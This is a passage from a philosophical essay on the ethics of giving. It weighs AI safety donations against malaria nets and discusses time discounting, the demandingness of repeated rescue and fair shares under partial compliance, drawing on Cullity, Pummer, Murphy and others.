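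Even if nearness did strengthen the duty, it would add little to the case for funding AI safety. By Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, $10,000 spent on AI safety saves an expected 0.8 lives among people now alive, spread over the whole world, while the same money spent on bed nets saves 2.5. If the donor lives in a town of 50,000, only 0.000005 of the lives saved by AI safety are expected to be neighbours'. For nearness to make AI safety match bed nets, the donor would have to count each neighbour about 340,000 times as much as a stranger abroad.

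### Discounting for time itself

Giving welfare less weight simply because it comes later, as many economists do, is called pure time discounting. If the yearly rate is *d*, a benefit *t* years from now counts for

1 / (1 + *d*)<sup>*t*</sup>

of what it would count for today. A rate of 1 percent looks harmless, but it compounds. Over 5,000 years, 1.01 multiplied by itself 5,000 times comes to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, so preventing one death now would matter as much as preventing that many then. Dividing by a million gives Mogensen's figure of 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> deaths for a one-in-a-million risk to one living person, roughly half a million times the number of people now alive.

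The table shows the effect of different discount rates. Its last column gives the number of lives today that would be equivalent to all the lives in Greaves and MacAskill's smallest future, if those lives were spread evenly over a million years.

| Yearly rate | Weight of a death in 30 years | Weight of a death in 5,000 years | All future lives, in present equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 trillion |
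| 0.1 percent | 0.97 | 0.007 | 100 billion |
| 1 percent | 0.74 | 1 in 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 10 billion |

Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey, John Rawls and Derek Parfit all rejected pure time discounting. Mogensen cites a 2018 survey of two hundred economists who had published on discounting, in which 38 percent favoured a rate of 0.1 percent or less. Economists including Kenneth Arrow and William Nordhaus defend a higher rate, partly because the present generation would otherwise have to save almost everything it produced.

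The prospect of having to sacrifice too much for future people is a poor reason to think later deaths matter less. Parfit suggests limiting the required sacrifice instead, which Mogensen finds more reasonable. The same is true of distance in space. Someone who finds Singer's principle too demanding may want a cap on giving, but would hardly propose discounting lives by 1 percent per mile. A child 5,000 miles away would then count for as little as a person 5,000 years from now does at a discount rate of 1 percent per year.

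### Uncertainty and ties to contemporaries

There are better reasons to give less to the distant future. One is that humanity may not survive that long. If it has a 0.1 percent chance of dying out each year, the chance that anyone is alive in 5,000 years is about 0.7 percent, so a precaution that helps only people living then will probably help nobody. The arithmetic is the same as in the table's middle row, but here the donor is allowing for the chance that there will be no one to help, as they would allow for the chance that a shipment of nets never arrives. They need not think that anyone who does live then matters less.

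A pure time preference stays the same whatever people learn about the future, while a discount for uncertainty should shrink if humanity becomes safer. Work on AI safety is meant to reduce the risk that such a discount reflects, so holding the rate fixed would be a mistake when estimating the work's value.

Economists also discount future money because people will probably be richer then and an extra dollar will be less useful to them, but that gives no reason to discount their lives.

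Someone might instead feel a special tie to their contemporaries. A mother who saves her own son before a stranger's doesn't think his death would be a greater loss to the world. Likewise, people could favour their contemporaries without thinking that later lives are worth less. The tie has some basis, since people alive now can trade with each other, share institutions and suffer from each other's decisions. But a donor in Leeds and a toddler in Malawi may have little in common beyond being alive at the same time.

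Partiality towards contemporaries lowers the weight of future people once, whereas a yearly discount keeps lowering it towards zero. People born in 2300 and 4300 would count equally, since neither group are contemporaries of anyone alive today. A tie to one's own descendants would fade over the generations, but hardly by a factor of 10<sup>21</sup>. Only a very strong preference for contemporaries would cancel out a future with thousands of times as many people.

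### The rights of people who do not exist yet

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, gives a more principled reason for putting the living first. Floris considers what present people owe to particular others and argues that distant future people already have rights against us, but weaker rights than the living have.

The argument that future people have rights now begins with a choice between two policies. One would protect people two thousand years from now from the worst effects of climate change, and the other would spend the same resources on trivial benefits for people today. Suppose present people choose the trivial benefits, but a generation living a century later repairs the damage, so nobody in the distant future suffers harm. Floris thinks present people have still wronged those future people by ignoring their claims when making the choice.

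It may seem impossible to wrong someone who doesn't exist. Floris compares future people with the dead, whose wishes can bind the living although they no longer exist. Future people count now as *expected persons*, meaning persons who are sufficiently likely to exist. (Floris sets the non-identity problem aside by holding that people can owe something to whoever comes to exist, without knowing who that will be.)

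The argument that these rights are weaker depends on where their importance comes from. The opportunity to provide education to a poor community is valuable only because providing it is valuable, so Floris argues that actually providing it is worth more than having the opportunity. In the same way, being an expected person matters only because being a person matters. Living people therefore have a higher moral status than future people have now, though future people will be fully equal once they exist.

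Although future people have a lower status on Floris's view, protecting them from climate disaster still comes before providing trivial benefits today. But when the interests on each side are equally weighty, feeding living people who can't meet their basic needs comes first. Floris concludes that improving the distant future can be a key moral priority, but not the overriding one that strong longtermism makes it.

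It is doubtful that weaker status now implies weaker duties now. Suppose someone plants a bomb in an office, set to go off in twenty years, when it will kill a worker aged 25 and an apprentice aged 15. The worker is alive today, but the apprentice has not been born. On Floris's account, the duty to the worker is more stringent. Yet both will die at the same moment in the same room, and it is hard to see why the apprentice has a weaker claim that the bomb not be planted. Floris allows that status might vary with the probability that someone will exist, which would narrow the gap if the apprentice is almost certain to be born. Some gap would remain, because even a person who is certain to exist would still derive their importance now from what they will become.

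Floris also doesn't say how many weaker claims it takes to outweigh a stronger one, which matters a great deal because the future could contain thousands of times as many people as are alive today. The rights Floris describes, such as rights to a sustainable environment and sufficient resources, give stronger grounds for protecting people who will live in a damaged world than for preventing extinction.

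### If the danger comes soon

Most of this dispute about time has little bearing on an AI catastrophe within the next few decades. Most of the victims would be people alive today, so they have full status on Floris's account and are the donor's contemporaries. Even someone who accepts pure time discounting at 1 percent would give a death in twenty years 82 percent of the weight of a death now. With that discount, $1 billion spent on safety would have to lower the chance of everyone's death by one in 34,000, rather than one in 41,000, to match aid costing $5,000 per life. Estimates of what the money achieves vary by a factor of more than two thousand, so an adjustment this small is unlikely to change where someone should give.

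Discounting matters much more to those whose argument relies on later generations. Without it, the lives that could follow outnumber the present population by about 12,000 to one. Discounted at 1 percent a year, they count as much as about ten billion present lives, and 8.2 billion people are alive now. So someone who discounts at that rate would judge humanity's dying out soon to be only about twice as bad as would someone who ignores future people altogether.

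## Whether repeated giving is still an easy rescue

A passer-by who pulls a child out of a pond can then go home, with no one else to rescue. A donor who spends $5,000 on mosquito nets to save about one child faces the same choice the next morning. Each gift may be an easy rescue for someone with money to spare, but a donor who had to make every such gift would have little left for anything else.

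This problem arises even for people who reject Singer's strong principle. Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, points out that it faces anyone who thinks people must save a life when the sacrifice is trivial. Counting one's own interests for much more than a stranger's doesn't help, because any weighting that still requires the first easy rescue also requires the thousandth.

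### One gift at a time, or the total

Cullity distinguishes two ways of working out what a donor owes. On the iterative approach, the donor considers each person in need as if they were the first, and must help unless helping this one person would be too great a sacrifice. On the aggregative approach, the donor adds that sacrifice to everything they have given before. Suppose someone has given away $200,000 over the years and receives an appeal for another $50. On the iterative approach, they need a good enough reason to keep the $50, whereas the aggregative approach lets them count the $200,000 as a reason to decline.

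There is a good argument for the iterative approach. The reason to help a child with malaria is that the child needs help, and having helped other children doesn't make this child less ill. On this view, as Koltonski explains in *But I've Got My Own Life to Live*, whatever sacrifice people must make for the first person, they must also make for "the thousand-and-first person". They have to keep giving until there are no more lives to save, or until saving one more would by itself require a sacrifice large enough to excuse refusing. Cullity calls this the Extreme Demand. Giving up a cinema ticket, a book or a dinner out is never that large a sacrifice, so people would have to give up each in turn.

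Cullity nevertheless rejects the Extreme Demand, with an argument about what duties to help others presuppose:

1. People must sometimes help others get things besides survival. If someone could reunite two old friends by passing on a phone number, it would be wrong not to bother.
2. A person's interest in something cannot create a duty to help them get it if it would be wrong for them to have it. When a gangster's gun jams, nobody has to fix it for the gangster's sake.
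3. So if people must help others enjoy friendship, music and the like, enjoying these things is not wrong, for others or for themselves.
4. The Extreme Demand implies that enjoying them *is* wrong whenever the same time and money could save lives.
5. So the Extreme Demand conflicts with ordinary judgments about when people must help, and those judgments were the starting point of the argument for it.

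Cullity thinks the point applies to saving lives too. Survival is good for a drowning man largely because of the friends and projects he will go back to. If it were wrong for him to have those, it would be hard to explain why saving him is good for him.

On this view, donors may add up what they have given and stop when the total sacrifice is so large that other people could have a duty to help them avoid it. *Requirement* (2004), a chapter of Cullity's book *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, describes the result as demanding but not puritanical. Cullity suggests that if people in mortal danger turned up everywhere he went, he might spend his mornings saving them and his afternoons living his own life.

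The second step is the weakest. Brand-Ballard, reviewing *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, objects that the gangster's aim is wrong in itself, whereas learning the violin is wrong, if at all, only because there are lives to save instead. Suppose someone drops a bag of diamonds in a river, and they stole all but a few of them. The few they own are still some reason to retrieve the bag, even if the theft is a stronger reason not to. Likewise, a drowning man who should have lived more generously still has a claim to rescue, and leaving him in the water would not help anyone else.

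Koltonski has a more direct counterexample. A woman in a clean suit is about to wade in after a drowning man, whom a bystander could easily save instead. Her interest in keeping her suit clean gives the bystander a reason to step in, even though it would be wrong for her to keep it clean if no one else saved the man. Koltonski argues that people's interest in having their own lives is likewise a reason to end desperate poverty, so that living those lives is no longer wrong.

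These objections show that someone can accept the Extreme Demand without contradicting themselves, but accepting it still means giving up much of ordinary morality. Koltonski grants that many everyday duties to help would turn out not to be duties, and explains that they seem obvious only because the people in desperate need are out of sight.

### Lisa and the daily ponds

*Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (Timmerman 2015) challenges Singer's principle more directly. In its example, Unlucky Lisa learns that hackers are taking $200 from her bank account every five minutes and will continue until she goes to the bank in person. On the way, she passes hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a child drowning in it. Saving each child takes her about five minutes, nobody else is there to help, and any children she hasn't saved when she enters the bank will drown. The same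 thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

Under the strong form of the principle, Lisa must keep saving children until she can barely afford a studio apartment and a healthy diet. She must then do the same every day, so she can never rebuild her life. Timmerman thinks that at least once in the next 80 years she is allowed to stop early enough to enjoy something like a play. If so, the strong form is false, since a play matters far less than a child's life.

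Timmerman argues that readers of Singer's example don't notice this because they assume that the passer-by has rarely had to save children before and won't often have to again. Their judgment about a single sacrifice is poor evidence for a principle that would require the same sacrifice every day.

Lisa could save 36 children in the time it takes to watch a three-hour play, and people who keep that in mind may be less sure that going is permissible. Singer could also reply that intuitions about particular cases are unreliable. Timmerman answers that anyone who dismisses the judgment about Lisa for that reason must also dismiss the one about the single child. Singer could still defend the principle as plausible in its own right, but he could no longer claim that readers' reaction to the pond already commits them to it.

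The case is a weaker objection to the moderate form. Giving up one evening at the theatre is not morally significant, but living a whole life without theatre, books or art could well be. The moderate form doesn't specify which of these sacrifices to consider, so it is compatible with either of Cullity's approaches.

Timmerman thinks Lisa must save some of the children, probably a great many, though far fewer than the strong form requires. He thinks people in rich countries should give aid agencies as much as she would have to give up.

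### One stranger a minute

In chapter 6 of *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer imagines needs that arise even faster. Every minute, another stranger will die unless the helper spends $3,000. Saving all 1,440 people each day would cost about $4.3 million, so someone with $10 billion would run out of money in a little over six years.

Pummer's article *When Can You Refuse to Rescue?* describes a case in which someone is drowning thousands of miles away, and pressing a button would put a lifebuoy within their reach. Pummer thinks the helper must press it, even at a significant sacrifice of money or time. But if another stranger needed the button every hour for the rest of the helper's life, the helper would not have to press it every time, even if each press required very little sacrifice.

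On Pummer's view, the requiring reason to save the 500th stranger is as strong as the reason to save the first, since each will die without help. But the permitting reason changes, because it depends on how much of the helper's own life goes into helping. In a review of *The Rules of Rescue*, Muñoz explains that this reason grows as the sacrifices add up over a lifetime.

This answers the argument for the iterative approach. Past gifts don't weaken the reason to help the next child, but they can make it acceptable to refuse, because the donor now has a stronger reason not to give than before.

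Pummer counts always having to be on the alert for people in need as a sacrifice, as well as giving money. Some of a person's other commitments can also reduce what they owe to strangers. As Muñoz summarises the book, a parent's medical bills can justify giving less to charity, but commitments to a pickleball club cannot.

### Having done enough, and going to have done enough

Suppose people must use at least 10 percent of their lifetime money and time to help strangers. If they could refuse to help only after they had already done that much, a new graduate would have to spend the first four years of a 40-year career saving lives, with breaks only for food and sleep. Pummer finds this implausible. A more lenient rule would let people refuse as long as they could still reach 10 percent later. But then someone who could live on half their pay could give nothing for 32 years and half of everything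 for the last eight, and many people who planned to do that would never start.

Pummer's solution is that people may refuse to give if they reasonably expect to have done enough by the end of their lives. A 25-year-old who gives by standing order and usually keeps promises can expect this, but one who has intended to start giving since college and still hasn't probably can't, and so should give now.

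Someone who does far more than a lifetime's worth of good in their twenties has certainly done enough. Yet Pummer admits it may seem implausible that they could spend the rest of their life "chilled out sipping margaritas".

Suppose someone refuses to make the small extra sacrifice of saving a stranger from drowning in a pond because they already give so much to charity. Most people find this much worse than declining to make another donation, and Pummer asks whether they can defend the distinction.

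One defence of the distinction between rescue and charity is that people rarely find someone drowning. Saving everyone they find might ruin one pair of shoes in a lifetime for most people, which hardly affects their freedom to live as they like. Responding to every charity appeal would take nearly everything they have. The distinction would disappear if people came across drowning strangers as often as they receive appeals, as Lisa does.

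A donor who has reached their limit might object that losing $200 is the same sacrifice whether they ruin their shoes in a rescue or give the money to charity. But another appeal will follow the donation, and the same reasons for giving will apply again, whereas the donor will probably never come across another child drowning in a pond. The defence is weaker when a rare rescue is very expensive, as it is for the owner of Unger's Bugatti, who could lose their life savings in a single rescue.

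### Where to stop

Pummer thinks people must give up an hour to save a life but need not give up a decade, and admits that the limit between them is unclear. Pummer also thinks the better-off can owe more, since giving ten percent of income leaves someone on $1 million a year with $900,000 and someone on $25,000 with $22,500.

A limit can be real even if it is vague, just as some people are old even though nobody can say exactly when a person becomes old. The more serious objection is that, wherever the limit is, the next $5,000 would save a life just as the last did, and would be hardly any harder to give.

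Defenders of Singer's stricter view conclude that no such limit exists. Koltonski agrees that people are entitled to live their own lives but thinks this entitlement doesn't reduce what they owe. Instead, it gives them a complaint against whoever is responsible for a world in which they owe so much. Koltonski compares them to someone who has to enlist because another country has invaded. The duty to fight takes over his life, and the invader has wronged him by creating that duty, even before anyone fires a shot. Koltonski also imagines a 20-year-old who suddenly becomes the only carer for a disabled sibling and might have to give up becoming a musician if public services are poor. The carer would have the same duty in a society with good services, but a society with poor services also wrongs the carer.

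By the same reasoning, an AI company that created a serious danger would wrong both the people it put at risk and the people who had to abandon their own plans to deal with it.

These comparisons explain well how a duty can be both binding and unfair, but they are less convincing as evidence that donors have such a duty. The soldier has one country to defend and the carer has one sibling, while a donor under the Extreme Demand has millions of people to save and will never finish. Koltonski claims only to show that the strict view can take people's own lives seriously, not that the view is correct. On Pummer's account, past sacrifices can excuse a refusal without making the next person matter less, which is a reason to doubt the strict view.

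### An accountant's pledge

Suppose an accountant earns $60,000 a year for 40 years, or $2.4 million in all, and gives to charities that save a life for $5,000. The table compares three ways of giving, ignoring tax and pay rises.

| Plan | Total given | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent every year | $240,000 | 48 |
| 40 percent for ten years, then nothing | $240,000 | 48 |
| Everything above $25,000 every year | $1.4 million | 280 |

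If 10 percent is enough, an accountant who has pledged it and expects to keep the pledge may decline further appeals from the first year onward. They must still rescue a child they come across drowning in a pond. The third plan is roughly what the iterative approach requires if nobody can live decently on less than $25,000. It saves 232 more people than the pledge, and a defender of the strict view will say that the accountant lets those people die to live on $54,000 instead.

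Cullity's test would probably require an accountant with no dependants to give more than 10 percent of their income. Giving 20 percent would leave $48,000 a year, and someone can have friends, hobbies and a good deal of pleasure on that.

### Whether long shots count

Suppose the accountant keeps the 10 percent pledge but gives half of it to AI safety. Over 40 years, $120,000 goes to nets and saves 24 people. The other $120,000 will almost certainly save nobody, because its chance of averting a catastrophe is about one in 830 million by Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate.

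Pummer holds that permission to stop giving comes from sacrifice. If so, both halves count equally, because the accountant has given up $240,000 either way. Similarly, someone who wades into a pond to save a child has lost their shoes even if they reach the child too late.

It is better to count the sacrifice than the expected lives saved, because the number of lives depends so heavily on which estimate the accountant accepts that nobody could plan a lifetime of giving around it. On one estimate, the AI half saves about 9.6 people now alive, so the accountant would have to spend another $72,000 on nets to match the original 48, bringing the total to 13 percent of their income. By Hazem's rule, the AI half saves about 245 people, five times as many as the whole pledge would save through nets. On Jones's baseline assumptions, it saves about a tenth of one person.

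Sacrifice can't be all that counts, however. Someone who spends 10 percent of their income on a scheme with no real prospect of helping anyone hasn't done enough. They must seriously try to help, and should be able to explain how their attempt might work. Many AI safety projects would pass that test.

A gift can therefore count towards having done enough even if it was so unlikely to help that nobody was required to make it. It would be odd to tell someone who had donated a kidney to a stranger that the donation didn't count because it was optional.

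### One allowance or two

If the limit depends on how much of a person's life goes into helping others, aid and AI safety work both count toward the same lifetime limit. Dangerous AI then gives people another way to reach that limit without raising it. The iterative approach also requires about the same total with or without AI, because global poverty alone is enough to bring donors down to the point where they may stop.

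The best case for a separate allowance is that AI safety also protects the donor, which makes it partly a joint project. Cullity thinks duties to cooperate are distinct from duties to help. On this account, people must contribute to a joint project when its aim is important enough, contributions of that kind further the aim, and people have only weak reasons not to join in. This holds even if one person's contribution makes no perceptible difference. For example, a bus service can keep running despite one unpaid fare, but passengers must still pay because the service depends on fares.

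By that standard, a donor can't excuse themselves from funding AI safety merely because their gift has a one-in-ten-billion chance of success. They might still say the project doesn't depend on small gifts. Cullity notes that cities don't rely on volunteers to keep the streets free of litter, and AI safety research may not need donations from accountants if governments and large foundations can pay for it.

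Duties to cooperate also add up, because there are so many worthwhile joint projects that contributing to all of them would leave no time for a life of one's own. Cullity uses the same kind of argument to limit these duties, since many joint projects exist to help people live fulfilling lives. So even if contributions to AI safety were counted separately, there would still be a limit on the total a person must contribute.

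### A short period of danger

Catastrophes may be an exception to the rule that people can eventually stop helping. Barry and Lawford-Smith, in *On Satisfying Duties to Assist*, observe that most people think someone who has done enough can refuse to do more. But the same people may accept that refusing is always wrong in some emergencies, or when one can prevent a catastrophic risk, at least if helping requires no significant additional sacrifice.

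This exception fits the engineer on the night shift, who alone can stop an AI system from escaping.

The accountant's position is different. There may be only one AI catastrophe to avert, but no single gift will avert it, and the accountant can give towards that goal every payday. For donors, AI risk is therefore an ongoing need, though possibly a temporary one. If the danger lasted ten years, giving an extra 10 percent for that time would cost the accountant $60,000, or 2.5 percent of lifetime earnings. That is much less demanding than giving an extra 10 percent for life. But if each new generation of AI systems brought a new danger, or if engineered pandemics came next, people could make the same case every decade, and the accountant would end up giving the extra 10 percent for life.

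A short period of danger also affects when to give. The lifetime account lets people give early or late, as long as they can expect to have done enough by the end of their lives. A donor who waits until year 30 can still buy nets, although too late for the children who needed them earlier. But if the danger from AI passes in year ten, a donation to AI safety in year 30 would come too late to help prevent a catastrophe.

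An accountant who wanted to help with AI could therefore follow the table's second plan, giving $24,000 a year to AI safety and living on $36,000 for ten years. In year 11 they would have used up their allowance and could refuse to buy any bed nets, though children would still be dying of malaria. The accountant would then be like the retired saint with the margaritas, except that they would probably have saved nobody.

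## Whether others' failure to help changes what each person owes

Donors face an endless series of appeals partly because most people who could help don't. If everyone with money to spare gave some, each would need to give only a little. Philosophers call it partial compliance when some of the people who share a duty fail to do their part, and they disagree about whether the others must then do more to make up for it.

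### The £5 argument

Singer discussed the problem in his 1972 article *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, which Giving What We Can reprints. He considers a case in which £5 to the Bengal Relief Fund from everyone in circumstances like his would pay for all the food, shelter and medical care the refugees needed. (At his estimate of £464 million a year, this would take about 93 million people.) He has no reason to give more than anyone else in the same position, so it seems he has no obligation to give more than £5.

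Singer accepts both premises but says the conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise is about what would happen if everyone gave, so the argument shows only that he would owe no more than £5 in that case. Most people won't give, and a sixth pound will prevent suffering that the first five don't.

This reply seems to have an absurd consequence. If everyone expects others to do nothing and gives as much as they can, the fund will end up with more than it can use. Singer answers that this could happen only if everyone gave at about the same time without expecting each other's gifts. Otherwise, later donors can see how much the fund still needs.

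### Murphy and Cohen

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Liam Murphy (2000) defends something close to the £5 conclusion. He argues that the usual complaint against utilitarianism, that it demands too much, does little more than affirm the status quo. He thinks the real problem is that utilitarianism is unfair to the people who obey it, since they have to do more whenever others do less. On his fair-share view, a person may have to give until their expected well-being falls to the level it would be at if everyone did their part from now on, but no further.

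Mogensen explains this limit by comparing two kinds of shortfall. If a storm destroys half of a relief shipment, donors have to deal with the loss as best they can. But if half of the donors refuse to pay, the shortfall comes from people who could still do their duty, and that duty remains theirs even when everyone knows they won't do it.

L. Jonathan Cohen reached a similar view in 1981 by asking what would happen if people widely accepted a rule that made conscientious people give more whenever others gave less. Such a rule would encourage the others to give less. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, quotes Cohen's worry that someone tempted to hold back will count on "those with tenderer consciences than himself" to make up the difference.

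Chahboun, in *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory*, compares sharing a duty to rescue to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Likewise, a country that scrapped its rescue boats could leave its neighbour to save everyone at sea. If too many countries did the same, the rest could not cope.

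The incentive argument is persuasive when a few large parties are watching each other. It is much weaker for charity, because someone who keeps their £5 has no particular reason to think a stranger will give £10.

### A share of ending poverty

Calculating a fair share requires a total cost and a number of people to divide it among. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) estimated the total cost of paying people cash until only 1 percent of the population remained in extreme poverty. They used household surveys from 23 countries, which together have half of the world's poor. A real programme can't observe exact incomes, so it has to rely on signs such as whether a family's roof is tin or thatch, and some of the money goes to people who don't need it. With perfect information, the same reduction would cost less than a fifth as much.

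*What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost* (Levitt, 2026) extrapolates that ending extreme poverty worldwide, with the poverty line at $2.15 a day, would cost $318 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of global GDP.

Suppose one billion affluent people split the bill equally. That number is an assumption, since nobody has settled who counts as affluent. Each would owe $318 a year. If only one in ten paid, each of those paying would have to give $3,180 to cover the whole bill, but on the fair-share view they would still owe only $318 each.

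Paul Niehaus, one of the researchers, tells people to give 0.3 percent of their income instead, which is $180 for the accountant earning $60,000. That rate covers the cost only if everyone in the world pays it, including the poor.

Over a 40-year career, $318 a year comes to $12,720. Spent on mosquito nets, that would save two or three people, while the accountant's 10 percent pledge would save 48. However, $318 is probably too low for full compliance with Singer's principle, because children in families living on $2.20 a day also die of malaria.

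### The second child

The standard objection to the fair-share view involves two drowning children and two bystanders, either of whom could easily save both. One bystander walks away, and the other saves one child. On Murphy's view, the one who helped has done their fair share and may leave the second child to drown. Finley notes that Murphy accepts this conclusion even for drowning children.

That is very hard to believe. The blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) points out that fair shares might be unfair to the child too. If the remaining bystander shouldn't have to suffer for someone else's failure, neither should the child, who stands to lose far more.

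Anja Karnein thinks people often must take up the slack, but she agrees with Murphy that it is unfair for the remaining bystander to have to save two children, and that responsibility for the second child still lies with the person who left. She argues that what rescuers owe the child is a separate question from how they should treat each other, so the remaining bystander can have both a duty to the child and a grievance against the person who left.

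Zofia Stemplowska considers the reverse case, in which someone does more than their share. Ten children are drowning, ten adults are present, and one adult saves all ten children with no noticeable effort. If each adult's duty depended only on their original share, the other nine would still have a duty to save a child each, though no child was left in the water. So a person's duty depends on what remains to be done. Since one adult's extra effort can cancel the others' duties, an adult's failure to help can presumably add to them.

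Stemplowska limits this argument to people in dire need. If a lecturer refuses to mark their share of exam papers, Stemplowska doubts that colleagues have a duty to mark them instead. That limit seems sensible, and people at risk of dying from malaria or an AI catastrophe would clearly be in dire need.

David Miller takes a middle position in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*. In his example, Ben and Charles borrow Mary's car and accidentally damage it, so each owes her half the cost of the repair. If Ben refuses to pay, Charles doesn't owe Ben's half. Similarly, Miller argues, if five people could save five victims but four refuse to help, justice requires only that the fifth person save one victim. The fifth may still have a *humanitarian* duty to save the others, and would be at fault for walking away. But nobody could justifiably force the fifth to save them, and their complaint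 would be against the four who refused.

Miller's distinction matters for deciding who should pay compensation, but it won't reassure someone who wants to know whether they may leave the second child, since Miller still considers leaving wrong, though not unjust. In *Taking up the slack?* (2013), Miller also mentions gifts to aid agencies as a possible case of this kind. If so, an affluent person who has given their $318 may still have a humanitarian duty to give more.

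### The people who hold back

Finley agrees that the unfairness is real but blames it on the people who hold back. On Finley's account, they wrong both the victims they fail to help and the rescuers who have to do more as a result. In October 2013 a boat carrying around 500 migrants sank near the Italian island of Lampedusa. Italy then used its navy to search for other boats, and people credit the programme with saving about 200,000 lives in a year. Italy asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. If the other countries had refused, Italy would have had a fair complaint against them, but that complaint would not have given it permission to let the next boat sink.

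It is harder to say who has wronged whom when many people fail to help. Finley imagines six children and three swimmers, each of whom can easily save two children and at most three. Smith and Jones do nothing, so the third swimmer saves three. Jones argues that this did not add to the third swimmer's burden, because the third swimmer would still have had to save three if Jones had helped and Smith had not. Smith can say the same. Finley replies that their failures together created the burden, and that each of them ignored a good reason to help. Otherwise, a person could escape blame merely because someone else was equally selfish.

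On this account, all needed rescues form one pool. If France helps migrants in Bulgaria instead of Italy, it has still done its share. Likewise, a person who gives their full share to malaria charities doesn't treat AI safety donors unfairly.

### When full compliance makes the duty heavier

In all these examples, each person has less to do if everyone helps. But *The limits of nonideal duties* (2024) argues that the fair-share view can support duties as extensive as those of people who take up the slack, or more extensive ones.

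Mogensen shows how this could happen when the aim is to protect the long-run future. Preventing extinction today achieves much more if later generations prevent it too. Suppose ten billion people live in each century after this one. If later generations are so reckless that every century carries a one-in-six chance of extinction, humanity can expect to last about six more centuries, with 60 billion lives. If they reduce the chance to one in a thousand, humanity can expect to last about a thousand centuries, with ten trillion lives. A $10,000 gift with a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting extinction now would therefore save an expected six future lives in the first case and a thousand in the second.

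The growth model behaves in the same way, because the case for saving so much depends on later generations not spending it all.

Murphy limits what each person owes to what they would owe if everyone, including people not yet born, complied from now on. Full compliance would make protecting the future more valuable, so the limit rises and no longer protects anyone from large demands. But it is only a maximum, so if later generations will in fact be reckless, nobody has to give as though they will be careful.

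This argument also assumes that extra money keeps reducing the risk. In the growth model, capital always earns a return, so more saving is always useful, but work on extinction risk might run out of useful things to fund. Suppose the $400 billion package of measures against AI, pandemics and nuclear war were all that money could usefully buy. A billion affluent people could pay for it by each giving $40 a year for ten years, however many people might live in the future.

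### No discount for past recklessness

A defender of fair shares might instead point to earlier generations. If they had saved more and been more careful with dangerous technologies, people today would be richer and safer. It seems unfair for people today to have to sacrifice more because their ancestors didn't do their part.

Mogensen argues that neither Murphy's reasoning nor Cohen's supports reducing what people owe now because earlier people failed to help. Murphy thinks we need not do other people's duties because those people can still do them. The dead can't, so no one is left who still has those duties. That is why Murphy's limit assumes full compliance only "from that point on". Cohen worries about encouraging people to hold back, but no rule adopted today can change how people behaved in 1945. Mogensen leaves open that someone may find another justification for the reduction.

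Many of the people whose recklessness with AI might matter are still alive. A company that released a dangerous system last year can't undo the release, but it can still pay to limit the damage. On Murphy's reasoning, the duty to do so remains the company's, and an outsider can decline to take it over.

### Dividing an unknown total

A fair share of AI safety spending is much harder to work out, because nobody knows how much money is needed. Jones finds that in the model's baseline, the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for about a decade on reducing the risk. Across the simulations that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, the best amount averages slightly more than 8 percent, but in many of them it is zero. The table shows what the accountant would owe if everyone paid the same percentage of income.

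| Spending on AI safety, as a share of GDP | Accountant's yearly share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 |
| 1 percent | $600 |
| 8 percent | $4,800 |
| 15.8 percent | $9,480 |

We can't reasonably blame someone for missing a target that could be anywhere in this range. Still, a person who gives nothing can't easily claim to have done their share, because Jones finds that at least 1 percent is worth spending in most scenarios.

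A stranger problem with Murphy's way of measuring sacrifice is that people can owe nothing because they would benefit from full compliance. An affluent donor gains little personally from the end of extreme poverty, so full compliance would leave them about $318 a year worse off. But if everyone paid for AI safety, the donor would be safer too. Suppose full compliance would cost the accountant $600 a year for ten years and lower their own risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. American agencies value a life at $10 million. At that rate, the extra safety is worth $10,000 to the accountant, more than the $6,000 it costs. They would be better off under full compliance than they are now, when almost nobody complies. Murphy's limit lets them stop giving once their well-being falls to its level under full compliance. It is already below that level, so they owe nothing.

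It is odd to excuse people from paying for protection because they would benefit from it. Murphy could answer that paying for shared protection is a matter of cooperation, not beneficence, so different rules apply. Counting later generations could also change the result, because full compliance might then cost people far more than their own safety is worth to them.

### When help works only if others join in

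In Jones's model, the first dollar spent on safety does the most good and each later dollar does a little less. If that is right, other people's failure to give makes a donor's gift more useful, because the best projects still need money. The same is true of aid, as the American aid freeze showed.

Some safety measures might instead achieve nothing until enough people take part. An agreement to inspect the computers that train advanced AI could fail if one leading country stayed out. In Finley's antidote case, which has the same structure, a poisoned person needs two ingredients, each useless alone. Smith refuses to hand over the first, while Jones offers the second and begs Smith to cooperate. The victim dies, but Jones isn't to blame. If neither had been willing, both would have been to blame, even though neither could have saved the victim alone.

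AI companies could apply this reasoning to themselves. Jones describes their race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company thinks that slowing down alone would change nothing. By Finley's standard, that belief doesn't excuse a company that wouldn't slow down even if the others agreed to. A company that would slow down if the others agreed to, and that works for such an agreement, is in the position of the Jones who offers the ingredient.

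A funding threshold need not reduce the expected value of a small gift. Suppose a project needs $100 million and achieves nothing with less. If the other gifts are equally likely to total any amount from zero to $200 million, a $10,000 gift has a one-in-20,000 chance of completing the funding and securing the whole benefit. If instead every dollar up to $100 million did equal good, the gift would have an even chance of adding one ten-thousandth of the benefit, which has the same expected value. But if the donor knows that other people will give only $5 million, the gift is useless. The money would be better spent on persuading others to give, or on a project that doesn't depend on other people's gifts.

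### When developers and governments do too little

Another of Miller's cases fits AI better than the one with two bystanders. A swimmer is in trouble, and the lifeguard says he will deal with it once he has finished his sandwich and his beer. A bystander dives in and saves the swimmer. Miller thinks the bystander has a humanitarian duty to rescue the swimmer, but could also have forced the lifeguard to act, and can demand compensation from him afterwards.

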